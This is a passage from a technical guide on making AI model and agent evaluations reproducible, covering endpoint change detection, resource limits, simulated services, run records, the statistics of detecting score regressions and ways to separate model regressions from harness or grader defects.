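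The month of notice is long enough to run the old and new models side by side on the same tasks, which is the only way to connect the old series of scores to the new one. This comparison is harder if the new model does not accept the old settings. Claude Opus 5.5 rejects four kinds of request that Opus 5 accepted, including requests that turn off thinking (the reasoning before the answer) or force the model to call a tool, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Migration* (2026). A team that has always tested with thinking off therefore cannot switch models without also changing that setting. To measure the two effects separately, it should turn thinking on for the old model and retest while that model is still available, then switch models.

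### Different providers of one open model

Dozens of companies serve the same open-weight models, often under the same names. One reason their results differ is the inference engine, the program that runs the model, such as vLLM or SGLang. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared engines on identical models. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed by 16.6 points between the best and worst engines. This is an extreme case, from the same model whose AIME scores varied widely with batch size and GPU type in Yuan and colleagues' tests. The ranking of models stayed the same in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, mostly because the models' scores were already far apart.

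*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book on the software that runs such models, attributes the differences partly to defaults that a user could correct and partly to rounding. Its experiments kept the engine the same and changed only the routine that computes attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the others. This changed the generated text on 39% to 55% of prompts. Few researchers report such details. Among papers that ran models locally and released no code, only about 36% named the engine.

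Customers of hosted models see the combined effect of engine, number format and hardware. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Accuracy on AIME 2025 ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, and speed varied twelvefold. The study attributes the accuracy gap to "Turbo" versions that use an 8-bit number format, though its caption gives the gap as 12.5 points rather than 9.5. Some of the gap is probably chance, since AIME has only 30 problems and scores would differ between the best and worst of even 19 identical endpoints.

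*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between a provider's price and its accuracy on the same model and task, although more expensive providers were faster. On harder tasks, accuracy differed between providers by tens of points. Providers also differ in how much text they let a model take in at once, according to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), so a long agent run that fits within one provider's limit may exceed another's.

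Testers should name the provider as well as the model. This matters most with gateways such as OpenRouter, which pass requests to more than 60 providers and may send consecutive runs to different ones. Testers should also log which provider answered each request, the number format it advertises and, if it discloses this, the engine it uses.

### Statistical tests of whether an endpoint has changed

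Testers who cannot inspect a model can still check whether the distribution of its outputs has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample problem, in which testers collect answers to the same prompts from two endpoints, or from one endpoint on two dates, and test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The method works but needs a lot of text for each check.

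Chauvin and colleagues found a far cheaper method for endpoints that return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. They send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. They repeat this $N$ times at each of two dates, average the log probability of each token at each date, and compute the mean difference:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

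Here $n$ is the number of different tokens seen, and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$. Because of rounding, $S$ is above zero even if nothing has changed. To find out how large $S$ can get by chance, the test pools all $2N$ replies, splits them at random into two groups, recomputes $S$, and repeats this many times. If the original $S$ is larger than nearly all the values from the random splits, the endpoint has probably changed.

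They tested the method on 290 slightly modified versions of five small open models. The statistic was higher for a modified model than for an unmodified one about 92% of the time, compared with 88% for repeating 100 algebra questions and 67% for Model Equality Testing. The difference between the method and the algebra questions is within the uncertainty, so the method's advantage over them is its lower cost. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with this method and $332 with the algebra questions.

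Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Endpoints at the provider Fireworks averaged 2.2 changes a year, and those at Chutes 0.8. At these rates, a six-month baseline on one endpoint would include about one change at Fireworks and 0.4 at Chutes.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues report that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter return log probabilities. For the rest, they detect changes to the model using prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. Such near-ties also make runs diverge at temperature 0. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the temperature is 0.01. If their scores are equal, each has a probability of 50%, and a change to the model that raises one score by just 0.02 lifts that token's probability to 88%. If one token leads by a full point, its probability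 is practically 100% before and after the same change, so the tester can't detect it.

To find such prompts, the researchers sent random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and kept those that produced more than one answer. For most commercial endpoints, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. They applied the method to 131 endpoints from 34 providers, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next-best method that uses only text.

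A positive result shows that something changed, but not what changed or whether scores will fall. *DiFR* (2025), which audited providers of a small Llama model, notes that output can diverge because of heavy quantisation or a harmless difference in how the provider formats the conversation. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which tested unofficial resellers of commercial models, cautions that a negative result does not certify faithful service, since the test covers only the sampled prompts.

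Even so, the results are worth logging next to the scores. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated checks to divide an endpoint's history into periods of stable behaviour. A tester can then avoid averaging runs from different periods.

### Reasoning effort and other defaults

When a request leaves out a setting, the provider fills in its default, which it can change without changing the model's name. Testers should therefore explicitly set reasoning effort, temperature, maximum output length and anything else the interface accepts, even when they want the current default. They should save the request as sent, along with any warning that the provider ignored a setting.

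An overlooked setting can lower a score. In its leaderboard run on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 generated 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and it sometimes failed because it reached the maximum output length. The maintainers had not turned on the option that raises this maximum to 128,000 tokens, and they think doing so might have helped.

### System prompt, harness and tool definitions

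These parts are usually the tester's own files, so a hash pins them well. But the harness may insert text at the last moment, such as today's date, a list of files in the folder or notes saved from earlier sessions. The model can then receive different prompts on Monday and Friday even if the prompt template has the same hash. Logging the complete prompt as sent solves this.

If the test covers a finished product, the tester may not see the system prompt. Three times in 2025, a modified system prompt reached users of the Grok assistant on the social network X, through rogue employees or a faulty update. A tester who can't see the prompt can only log the product's version, the date and the output.

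Harness code has a version identifier in the team's version control system. But most harnesses also rely on dozens of outside packages, and a fresh installation may fetch newer versions of them. A lock file, which lists the exact version of every package, prevents this. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that a third of the code repositories released with papers on locally run models did not specify any packages. Commercial harnesses that update themselves need to have automatic updates turned off, or at least have their version number included in every record.

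Tool definitions should have their own hash, because they are part of the model's prompt. Rewording a description can change how often the agent uses a tool, even if the tool itself hasn't changed. Some agents load definitions from a remote server at the start of a run, and the server's owner can change them at any time. For these agents, the record should contain the definitions the model received.

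### The container image

A container starts from an image, a stored copy of its files. A tester can request an image by its tag, such as "python:3.12", or by its digest, a hash of its contents. The image's owner can move the tag to a newer image, so a tester should use the digest to get the same files every time. The digest does not cover anything the agent downloads during the run. If the agent installs a package from the internet, it gets whatever version is current that day, unless the tester provides a local copy of the package repository.

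Terminal-Bench's maintainers treat pinning a moving dependency as a change that leaves old results valid. This is reasonable if they pin the version the old runs used. If the dependency had already changed before they pinned it, some of those runs used a different environment.

### Memory: the Anthropic experiment

Anthropic's experiment of February 2026 shows why it is a mistake to pin memory in the same way, at one exact number. Its engineers were running Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processor power for each task, and noticed that their scores did not match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

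Software that runs containers has separate settings for the amount of resources it reserves for a container and the amount at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended value, so any brief spike above that value killed the container. The leaderboard's service let containers exceed it temporarily.

The engineers then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended values (1x) to no cap at all, and kept the model, harness and tasks the same. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% at 1x to 2.1% at 3x and 0.5% with no cap. The success rate was 6 points higher with no cap than at 1x (p < 0.01), but it didn't rise in proportion to the fall in errors.

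Between 1x and 3x, errors dropped by 3.7 points while the success rate changed by less than 2 points, which is within the noise (p = 0.40). Most of the runs that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. Between 3x and no cap, errors fell by only 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer crashed had succeeded, those runs would explain less than half of this gain. The rest came from agents that used the extra memory to solve tasks in ways that were impossible under the cap, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

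In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they have started writing the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. The memory limit therefore affects both the models' scores and their ranking.

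Anthropic repeated the test on SWE-bench, running each of 227 problems ten times. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, which makes sense because those tasks need less memory. Anthropic gives no p-value for this difference. It saw the Terminal-Bench effect in several of its own models, though the size varied, and has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

### A guaranteed floor and a hard ceiling

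Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify two resource limits for each task, a guaranteed floor and a higher ceiling at which the system kills the container. The gap between them allows for brief spikes in use, while the ceiling stops agents from solving tasks by brute force. For a task with a recommended 2 GB, a 3x ceiling would be 6 GB.

To calibrate the ceiling, testers run the whole benchmark at the floor and at several multiples of it, recording infrastructure errors and success rates separately. They look for a multiple at which errors drop sharply but the success rate stays within noise of its value at the floor. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, three times the floor met this condition. Other benchmarks will need other multiples, so testers should report the one they used.

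Whether a difference is "within noise" depends on the number of runs, so with few enough runs even an unlimited ceiling would pass this rule. The p-value of 0.40 means only that the experiment did not detect a difference between the scores at 1x and 3x, not that the scores are equal. A tester should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then do enough runs to rule out a difference of that size.

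Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, applied the method to time and processor power as well as memory. The maintainers ran the tasks with generous limits and then chose settings that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. The maintainers also repaired 19 tasks, some of which had unreliable environments or graders, and removed eight. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or answers that exceed the maximum output length.

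The eight-hour limit is too loose to put pressure on the agent. This makes the results more stable, but an agent that takes seven hours scores the same as one that takes ten minutes. Anyone who cares about speed needs the running times, which should be recorded anyway.

### Outside services and the clock

An agent that searches the web or books flights depends on services that can change from one minute to the next. The simplest way to hold them fixed is to record their replies. A small program sits between the agent and the service, passes on each request during a first run, and saves the reply. In later runs, it returns the saved reply whenever it receives an identical request.

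Recording a tool's replies works well when the requests are predictable, as with a currency converter. It works badly for searches, because agents soon diverge and phrase their queries differently. The tester then has to decide how to handle a request with no saved reply. Returning an error penalizes the agent for a sensible query, returning the closest match may supply the wrong information, and contacting the live service means the tool is no longer held fixed. The tester should log the number of unmatched requests, since a rising count means that the recording no longer covers what the agent asks for.

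A simulated service is a working imitation with its own data. In a simulated shop, an agent can look up an order, issue a refund and then see that the balance has changed. A recording can show that change only if somebody recorded the same requests in the same sequence. The tester resets the simulated data before each run.

Both methods lose realism. Real services are slow at times, limit how many requests they accept, contain messy data and change their formats, whereas a simulation contains only what its author thought of. An agent can get a perfect score in the simulated shop and fail in a real one that takes 20 seconds to answer. Testers can add such faults to the simulation. They can also occasionally run a small set of tasks against the live service to check whether the simulation still resembles it, logging response times, error codes and full replies.

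The date matters too, because an agent told to book "next Friday" faces a different task each week. Testers can start the container's clock at a fixed date and let it run at normal speed, since stopping it would break time limits. A false date can make live services' security certificates appear expired or not yet valid, so this method works best with simulated services.

Simulating the start time also doesn't affect the model's provider. Anthropic's engineers noticed that success rates fluctuated with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slows the API, though they did not measure the effect. They suggest running a benchmark at several times and on several days. The real start time therefore belongs in the record with the simulated one.

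### Simulated users and graders

In tests of customer-service agents, a second language model often plays the customer. The tester should pin its version, provider, settings and prompt, just as for the agent. Its replies will still vary, partly because they depend on the agent's questions. A fixed script removes that variation, but it can't answer a question its author did not expect, so a useful question from the agent may look like a mistake. The tester should log the full conversation and any case in which the simulated customer broke its instructions, for example by revealing an order number too early.

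Graders are easier to handle, since testers can rescore old runs if they have saved the environment's final state as well as the transcript. A hash is enough to identify the version of a test script. A judging model can be retired like any other model, and *Deterministic Controls for AI Testing Infrastructure* warns that a replacement may grade more or less strictly. It offers no measurements, but a team can easily measure the difference by having both judges score the same saved outputs. If the old judge accepts 70% of them and the new one 66%, a drop of about 4 points in the next report is not evidence that the agent got worse. NAAIMES recommends validating automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also asks testers who refine a protocol to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

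### An example of a run record

The record below describes one run of the login task from the first section, with invented names and values. It has separate entries for what the tester requested and what happened.

```yaml
run:              login-empty-password, repeat 4 of 10
started:          2026-12-04 02:10 UTC
duration:         11 min 32 s

model:
  requested:      example-model-2026-09-14
  returned:       example-model-2026-09-14   # same in all 23 responses
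  provider:       ExampleCloud, fallback to others off
  engine:         not disclosed
  number_format:  8-bit (advertised)
  change_test:    p = 0.41 against 2026-11-01
settings:
  effort:         high
  temperature:    1.0
  max_output:     64000 tokens
  ignored:        none

system_prompt:    sha256 41c7…   # full text as sent: saved
harness:          commit 8e03d1a, lock file sha256 b52f…
tools:            sha256 07aa…   # list as received: saved

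environment:
  image:          sha256 9f2c…
  memory:         floor 2 GB, ceiling 6 GB, peak 2.4 GB
  processor:      floor 1 core, ceiling 3 cores
  time_limit:     60 min
  clock:          starts 2026-06-01 09:00, normal speed
  services:       package store, local copy of 2026-06-01
  unmatched:      0 requests
  simulated_user: none

grader:
  tests:          commit 2b9e77c
  judge:          example-judge-2026-05-02, prompt sha256 c310…
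  final_state:    saved

result:           pass
stop_reason:      agent reported completion
infra_errors:     none
```

The memory line shows why the record should include peak memory use as well as the limits. This run peaked at 2.4 GB, so with an exact limit of 2 GB the system would have killed the container and the same agent would have failed.

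## How many runs does it take to detect a change?

Suppose a team switches to a new model version, keeps everything else it can fixed, and runs the same 500 tasks again. The score is two points lower. To judge whether the new version is worse, the team needs to know how much the score varies between runs when nothing changes.

### The standard deviation of one pass

As before, let $p_i$ be the probability that the system passes task $i$, so that one run has a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)$. This ranges from 0.25 for a task the system solves half the time to zero for one it always or never solves. If the runs of different tasks are independent, their variances add up. The score for a pass is the sum of the $N$ results divided by $N$, and dividing a sum by $N$ divides its variance by $N^2$:

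$$\text{Var(score)} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i) = \frac{v}{N}, \qquad \text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{v}{N}}$$

Here $v$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over the tasks. With 500 tasks and $v = 0.10$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.10/500} = 0.014$, or 1.4 points. The standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points in the 60,000-run study correspond to $v$ between about 0.02 and 0.16.

The nightly drop from 80% to 74% in the first section came from only 100 tasks. If $v$ is again 0.10, the difference between two single passes has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Chance alone would then produce a gap of six points or more, in either direction, about 18% of the time.

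To estimate $v$, a team needs at least two runs per task. If a task succeeded in $c$ of $K$ runs, the estimate of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is $c(K-c)/(K(K-1))$, and $v$ is the average over all tasks. Many testers instead calculate the standard deviation of a few total scores, which is less precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) simulated five runs of 100 tasks, each with a 50% chance of success. The variance estimated from the five totals was about 500 times as variable as the one estimated from the individual tasks. In that example, the estimate from totals is typically off by about 70%, and the estimate from individual tasks by about 3%. The difference in precision is smaller when most tasks are very easy or very hard.

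Calculating both is still worthwhile, because the formula assumes that tasks succeed or fail independently. If the totals vary much more than the formula predicts, something is probably affecting many tasks at once, such as a slow service.

### From the standard deviation to the number of passes

If the team runs $R$ passes of each configuration, the difference between the two averages has a variance of $2v/(NR)$. Its square root is the standard error. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the team reports a change if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A real drop of exactly that size would pass the test only half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call 80% power, the real drop $\delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for $R$ gives

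$$R = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,v}{N\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times 0.10}{500 \times 0.02^2} \approx 7.9$$

So detecting a two-point drop takes eight passes of each configuration, or 8,000 runs, and the team will still miss one such drop in five. With a single pass of each, it could reliably detect only drops of 5.6 points or more. The table shows how many passes of each configuration are needed in other cases with 500 tasks.

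| Average of $p(1-p)$ | 1-point drop | 2-point drop | 5-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 32 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 48 | 12 | 2 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many passes. Bjarnason and colleagues get similar figures from their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, with nine passes of each agent needed to detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference.

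A team that already has 20 passes of the old configuration needs only five of the new one to detect a two-point drop. This works only if the old passes are still comparable, and they may not be if the environment has changed since they were run.

### When the tasks are a sample

The calculation above concerns accuracy on these 500 tasks. For generalized accuracy, the team also has to allow for the choice of tasks. An update may help with some tasks and hurt on others, so a different 500 could have given a different net change. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adds a term for this:

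$$\text{Var(difference)} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{v_A}{R} + \frac{v_B}{R}\right)$$

The subscripts refer to the two configurations, and $\omega^2$ is the variance across tasks of the true change in success probability. More passes shrink the last two terms but not $\omega^2$.

If the true changes in the example have a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks, the team needs 13 passes of each configuration, instead of eight, to detect an average drop of two points. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the team needs 68 passes. At 16 points, no number of passes is enough, so the team needs more tasks.

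A standard deviation of 10 points is realistic for a new model version. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions from three benchmarks, asking each model every question 50 times. Between any two of the models, 12% to 24% of the questions on each benchmark showed a reliable change of at least 20 points. Those changes alone imply a standard deviation of at least 6 to 10 points. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models were inconsistent, so the figure may be lower on other tests.

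Wang criticises benchmark makers whose error bars include only run-to-run variability. The criticism is fair for a leaderboard, but a team checking only its own 500 tests can leave $\omega^2$ out of its error bars.

### Comparing task by task

Suppose the old configuration passes 250 of the 500 tasks and the new one passes 226, a drop of 4.8 points. A tester who sees only these two totals has to treat them as if they came from separate samples of tasks, which gives a standard error of 3.2 points. The one-sided p-value, the probability of a drop at least this large if nothing has changed, is 0.06.

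But both configurations attempted the same tasks, and most hard tasks are hard for both. *When LLMs get significantly worse* therefore uses a version of McNemar's 1947 test, which counts only the tasks on which the two results differ. Suppose 62 tasks went from pass to fail and 38 from fail to pass. If neither configuration is better, each of these 100 tasks was equally likely to change in either direction, and the probability that 62 or more would go from pass to fail is 0.01. This is much stronger evidence than the same totals give when the results are not paired by task.

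Flips are common even when nothing has changed. Two runs of task $i$ under one configuration disagree with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so with $v = 0.10$, about 100 of the 500 tasks will flip between two identical passes. A team that reads the list of newly failed tasks will find many false leads. When Xu and Wu drew one answer per question from each model, 175 comparisons went from right to wrong, but only 87 were reliable regressions when judged on all 50 answers. Confirming a drop in pass rate from 80% to 60% on one task takes about 80 runs of each configuration.

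Task-by-task results can also show where a model got worse even though its average improved. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points, but the newer model did reliably worse on 6% of the problems. The average would have misled a customer whose product depends on problems like those.

Pairing works best when combined with repeats. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of the problems, their totals from a single pass must differ by at least 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging over many passes lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

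Running tasks that rarely flip costs money but adds little to the comparison. *When LLMs get significantly worse* found that scores on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions in the benchmark MMLU-Pro never changed across ten slightly randomised runs. The remaining questions still contained 86% to 89% of the flips caused by two kinds of compression. But the shortened set no longer measures accuracy, and it leaves out the tasks that a model always solved, where a serious fault might be easiest to see.

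### Repeats are not new tasks

Eight passes through 500 tasks produce 4,000 results. Miller warns against treating repeated results as separate tasks, because several answers to one question are not independent draws from the pool of questions. Analysing the results that way would give a standard error of 0.8 points for one configuration's score at a success rate of 50%.

The figure of 0.8 is wrong for both purposes. With $v = 0.10$, the standard error of the average on these 500 tasks is 0.5 points. For the larger pool of tasks it is 1.8 points, because the sample still contains only 500 different tasks. A tester should first average the eight results for each task and then work with the 500 averages.

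Related tasks cause a similar problem. In the reading test DROP, many questions refer to the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get several wrong. Miller found that treating each passage's questions as one unit tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

### The A/A test

A team's procedure can be unreliable even if its formulas are correct, for example because failures are not independent or a script pairs the wrong runs. An A/A test checks the whole procedure. The team collects two sets of runs from the same configuration, labels one "old" and the other "new", and applies its usual grading, statistics and decision rule to both. Because the configuration is the same, any change the team detects is a false alarm.

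*When LLMs get significantly worse* includes such a test. The Amazon researchers ran a small Llama model on 25,282 questions at temperature 0, then repeated the same command. The score flipped on 1.31% of the questions, but the totals differed by only 0.02 points and the p-value was 0.63. They then changed the software, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU, one at a time. None of these changes should make the model worse, and the test found no significant drop after any of them. It did detect a drop of 0.79 points after they stored part of the model's working memory in 8 bits (p = 0.00002).

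Their claim that the method can confidently detect a drop of 0.3 points is less convincing. That drop was in a larger Llama model, and their three versions of the test gave p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. They count a drop as significant if any of the three is below 0.05, which can raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to as much as 15%.

One A/A comparison can expose a gross fault but can't measure the false-alarm rate. In 100 independent comparisons, a test at the 5% level should raise about five alarms, and ten or more would be suspicious. Repeated comparisons can also expose a bad decision rule. *LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026), a software company's blog post, reports ten identical passes through 150 school mathematics problems, with scores from 81.3% to 86.0%. A rule that treats any gap of three points as a regression would have raised an alarm in 10 of the 45 possible pairs,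 while a task-by-task test raised none.

A substitute that needs no new runs is to shuffle the labels, as Chauvin and colleagues did in their tests of endpoints. Xu and Wu shuffled the 100 answers to each question from two models 1,000 times and repeated their whole analysis each time. In at least 95% of the shuffles, the procedure found no reliable changes. But shuffling can't detect a disturbance that affected only one side of the comparison. Xu and Wu tested the three models one after another over two weeks, so a change at the provider during that time could look like a difference between models. Testing GPT-5.4 again at the end would have provided a check for this.

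For the same reason, an A/A test should cover the period over which the real comparison will run. *Smoothing Out LLM Variance for Reliable Enterprise Evals* (Siegel, 2025) reports that metrics in identical tests at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, swung by as much as 15% from one day to the next. Two runs on the same afternoon would probably have missed much of that. Models used as judges can also add variation. *From weeks to a day* (Saberidokht) reports that at Airbnb, the same judge's scores for the same data drift by about 1% between runs, while engineers are looking for improvements of only 1% to 3%. The engineers now save each score and reuse it whenever an identical output appears, which makes comparisons more stable but also preserves any mistake the judge made the first time.

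### Testing every night

A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable for one decision but not for a test that runs every night. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent nightly tests is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%. Comparing every night's scores with the same baseline passes makes the tests dependent, and a baseline that scored unusually high by chance can then cause a series of false alarms.

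The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by 30 and test each night at the 0.17% level. This keeps the monthly risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, but detecting a two-point drop on a given night takes 16 passes of each configuration instead of eight.

Checking the results after every pass and stopping as soon as they look significant also causes more false alarms. A sequential test allows for these checks by setting its stopping limits in advance. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts the best-known one, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, to agents because each run can cost up to a dollar.

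In the running example, a two-point drop means about 55% of the flips go from pass to fail, instead of 50%. The team starts with a ratio of 1. It multiplies the ratio by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, for each flip to a fail, and by 0.45/0.50, or 0.9, for each flip to a pass. The team stops and reports a drop if the ratio reaches 16, or stops and concludes that there is no drop of that size if it falls to 0.21. These limits come from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% power (0.80/0.05 and 0.20/0.95). On average, the test ends after about four passes of each configuration if the drop is real and three if nothing has changed, whereas a one-sided test with a fixed number of passes needs seven.

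Wald's test suits a single decision, such as whether to release an update. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats indefinite monitoring of a product as change-point detection, where the aim is to notice a shift soon after it happens without too many false alarms. Factories have long used control charts for this. The basic chart plots each night's score and raises an alarm if it falls more than three standard deviations below the baseline. With a baseline of 50% and a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the limit is 45.8%. A false alarm occurs about once every two years, but a lasting drop of two points takes 18 nights to detect on average.

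A cumulative sum chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, detects small, lasting drops sooner because it adds up the evidence from successive nights. Each night the team takes the shortfall from the baseline, subtracts an allowance of one point and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero if it becomes negative. The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds five points. With a baseline of 50%, scores of 48.5%, 47%, 49%, 46.5% and 47.5% bring the total to 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 5 and 6.5, so the alarm comes on the fifth night, although no single score was below 45.8%. This chart has about the same false-alarm rate as the basic one but detects a two-point drop in about six nights. The false-alarm rate and detection time both assume that the team knows the baseline accurately and that the nights are independent.

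Another option is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals wide enough that, with a probability of, say, 95%, all of them contain the true value. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that these intervals remain valid however often someone looks at them and whenever the monitoring stops. However, the interval on any given night is wider than an ordinary confidence interval. Whichever method detects a drop, the team should confirm it with fresh passes of both configurations, since the scores that triggered the detection were selected for being low.

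### Showing that there is no drop

As with Anthropic's comparison of memory limits, failing to find a significant drop does not show that performance is unchanged. Suppose four passes of each configuration give an average drop of 0.5 points, with a standard error of 1 point. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 2.5 points to a gain of 1.5, so the result isn't significant, but the true drop could still be large enough that the team would want to know about it. If 16 passes of each give the same average, the interval runs from a drop of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.5, and the team can rule out a two-point drop.

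In equivalence testing, the team first chooses the largest difference it can accept, called the margin, and then checks whether the whole interval lies within it. If only a drop matters, only the lower end has to lie within the margin. With a margin of two points and no real change, eight passes of each configuration give the team about an 80% chance of showing that the difference is within the margin. With a margin of one point, it needs 32 passes of each for the same chance.

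*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests concluding that two models are equivalent if their intervals overlap completely. This is unsafe without an equivalence margin, because the intervals of two quite different models can overlap completely when each model has only a few runs.

Xu and Wu call a question "practically equivalent" if the 95% interval for the change lies entirely within 20 percentage points of zero. They call it "inconclusive" if the interval extends beyond that range and they found no reliable change. Of 2,700 comparisons, 1,868 were practically equivalent and 375 were inconclusive. Even with 50 answers from each model, the interval for a question that both models answer correctly half the time extends almost 20 points in each direction. Nearly all the questions they could classify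 as equivalent must therefore be ones that the models almost always got right or almost always got wrong.

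## How can a model regression be told apart from a harness defect and from environmental noise?

Suppose new runs confirm that a team's success rate on its 500 tasks has fallen from 62% to 57% over a month in which it adopted a new model version and updated its harness. Either change could have caused the drop, as could the containers, the network or the grader. More runs of last month's and today's setups would measure the drop more precisely but not explain it, because several things changed together.

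The team should first rule out what causes it can without paying for new model output. It can do this by running the environment without a model, regrading saved runs and checking how it counted crashes. After that, it should pay for new runs that combine the old and new models with the old and new harnesses. If the results of these runs point to a cause, the team can search for the version, and then the step, at which the runs start to go wrong.

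### Running the environment without a model

Many agent benchmarks store a reference solution for each task, which is a set of commands that solves the task. Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench tasks, includes an "Oracle agent" that copies this solution into the container and runs it. This run uses no model, so if a solution passed last month and fails today, the environment or the grader has changed.

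Rerunning a task's reference solution is a good way to find drift. When Buchanan and colleagues audited the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, they found defects in 28, including 12 that had broken because outside packages, services or web pages had changed. They also asked inexpensive AI models to diagnose the tasks, but the models often disagreed about which tasks had drifted, so the researchers relied on the reruns.

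A passing reference solution doesn't show that the grader is fair. The most common defect, present in 16 of the 28 tasks, was a mismatch between the instructions and the tests. One test required the agent to leave a database file unchanged, byte for byte, which the instructions didn't mention. A reference solution can meet such a hidden requirement while a new model that solves the task in another valid way fails the test. That failure looks just like a model regression.

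A do-nothing agent, which ends the run immediately, tests whether the grader passes runs it should fail. A solver that has the answers tests for the opposite mistake. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used both checks on 720 generated office tasks, and the solver passed every time while the do-nothing agent failed every time. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) also runs both, but notes that agreement between a grader and its reference solution shows only that the two are consistent with each other.

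An agent that does nothing can correctly score above zero. In TAU-bench, where an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers, some tasks only require looking something up, and the grader passes them if the database is unchanged. The team should record the do-nothing score and watch for changes. A rise could mean containers now start with an earlier run's work still in them. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) checks for this more directly by building each environment twice from a clean state and comparing the files, calendars and emails.

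An agent that does nothing won't expose a grader that accepts half-finished work. *Screen2Bench* (2026) replayed scripted clicks and typing on 46 computer-use tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 had built by a baseline method, and the graders for 27 of them accepted an incomplete run. A script that stops halfway can catch this defect and takes little work to add to the other checks.

Agents often use more memory and time than a reference solution, so the team also needs a more realistic script. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) recommends turning an agent's log into a fixed script and stepping through it. The team can make scripts from last month's successful runs and replay them in fresh containers, running as many in parallel as in a normal test. If all 500 scripts pass, one for each task, the environment's average failure rate for these scripts is probably below 0.6%, far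 too low to explain a five-point drop. However, the scripts don't cover anything that only the new model does, such as installing a larger package.

None of these tests uses the part of the harness that exchanges messages with the model. To test that part, the team can replace the model with a program that returns saved replies in order, and run it with both harness versions. If the new harness drops an argument from a tool call, or cuts off a file that the old one delivered whole, the logs will differ at that point. The program can't change its replies in response to anything new, so this test covers only situations that arose in the saved runs.

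### Regrading saved runs

Regrading old runs isolates the effect of the grader, because the agent's work stays the same. The team can first rescore last month's runs with last month's grader, which should reproduce the recorded scores, and then rescore them with today's grader. Any difference between the two sets of scores comes from the grader.

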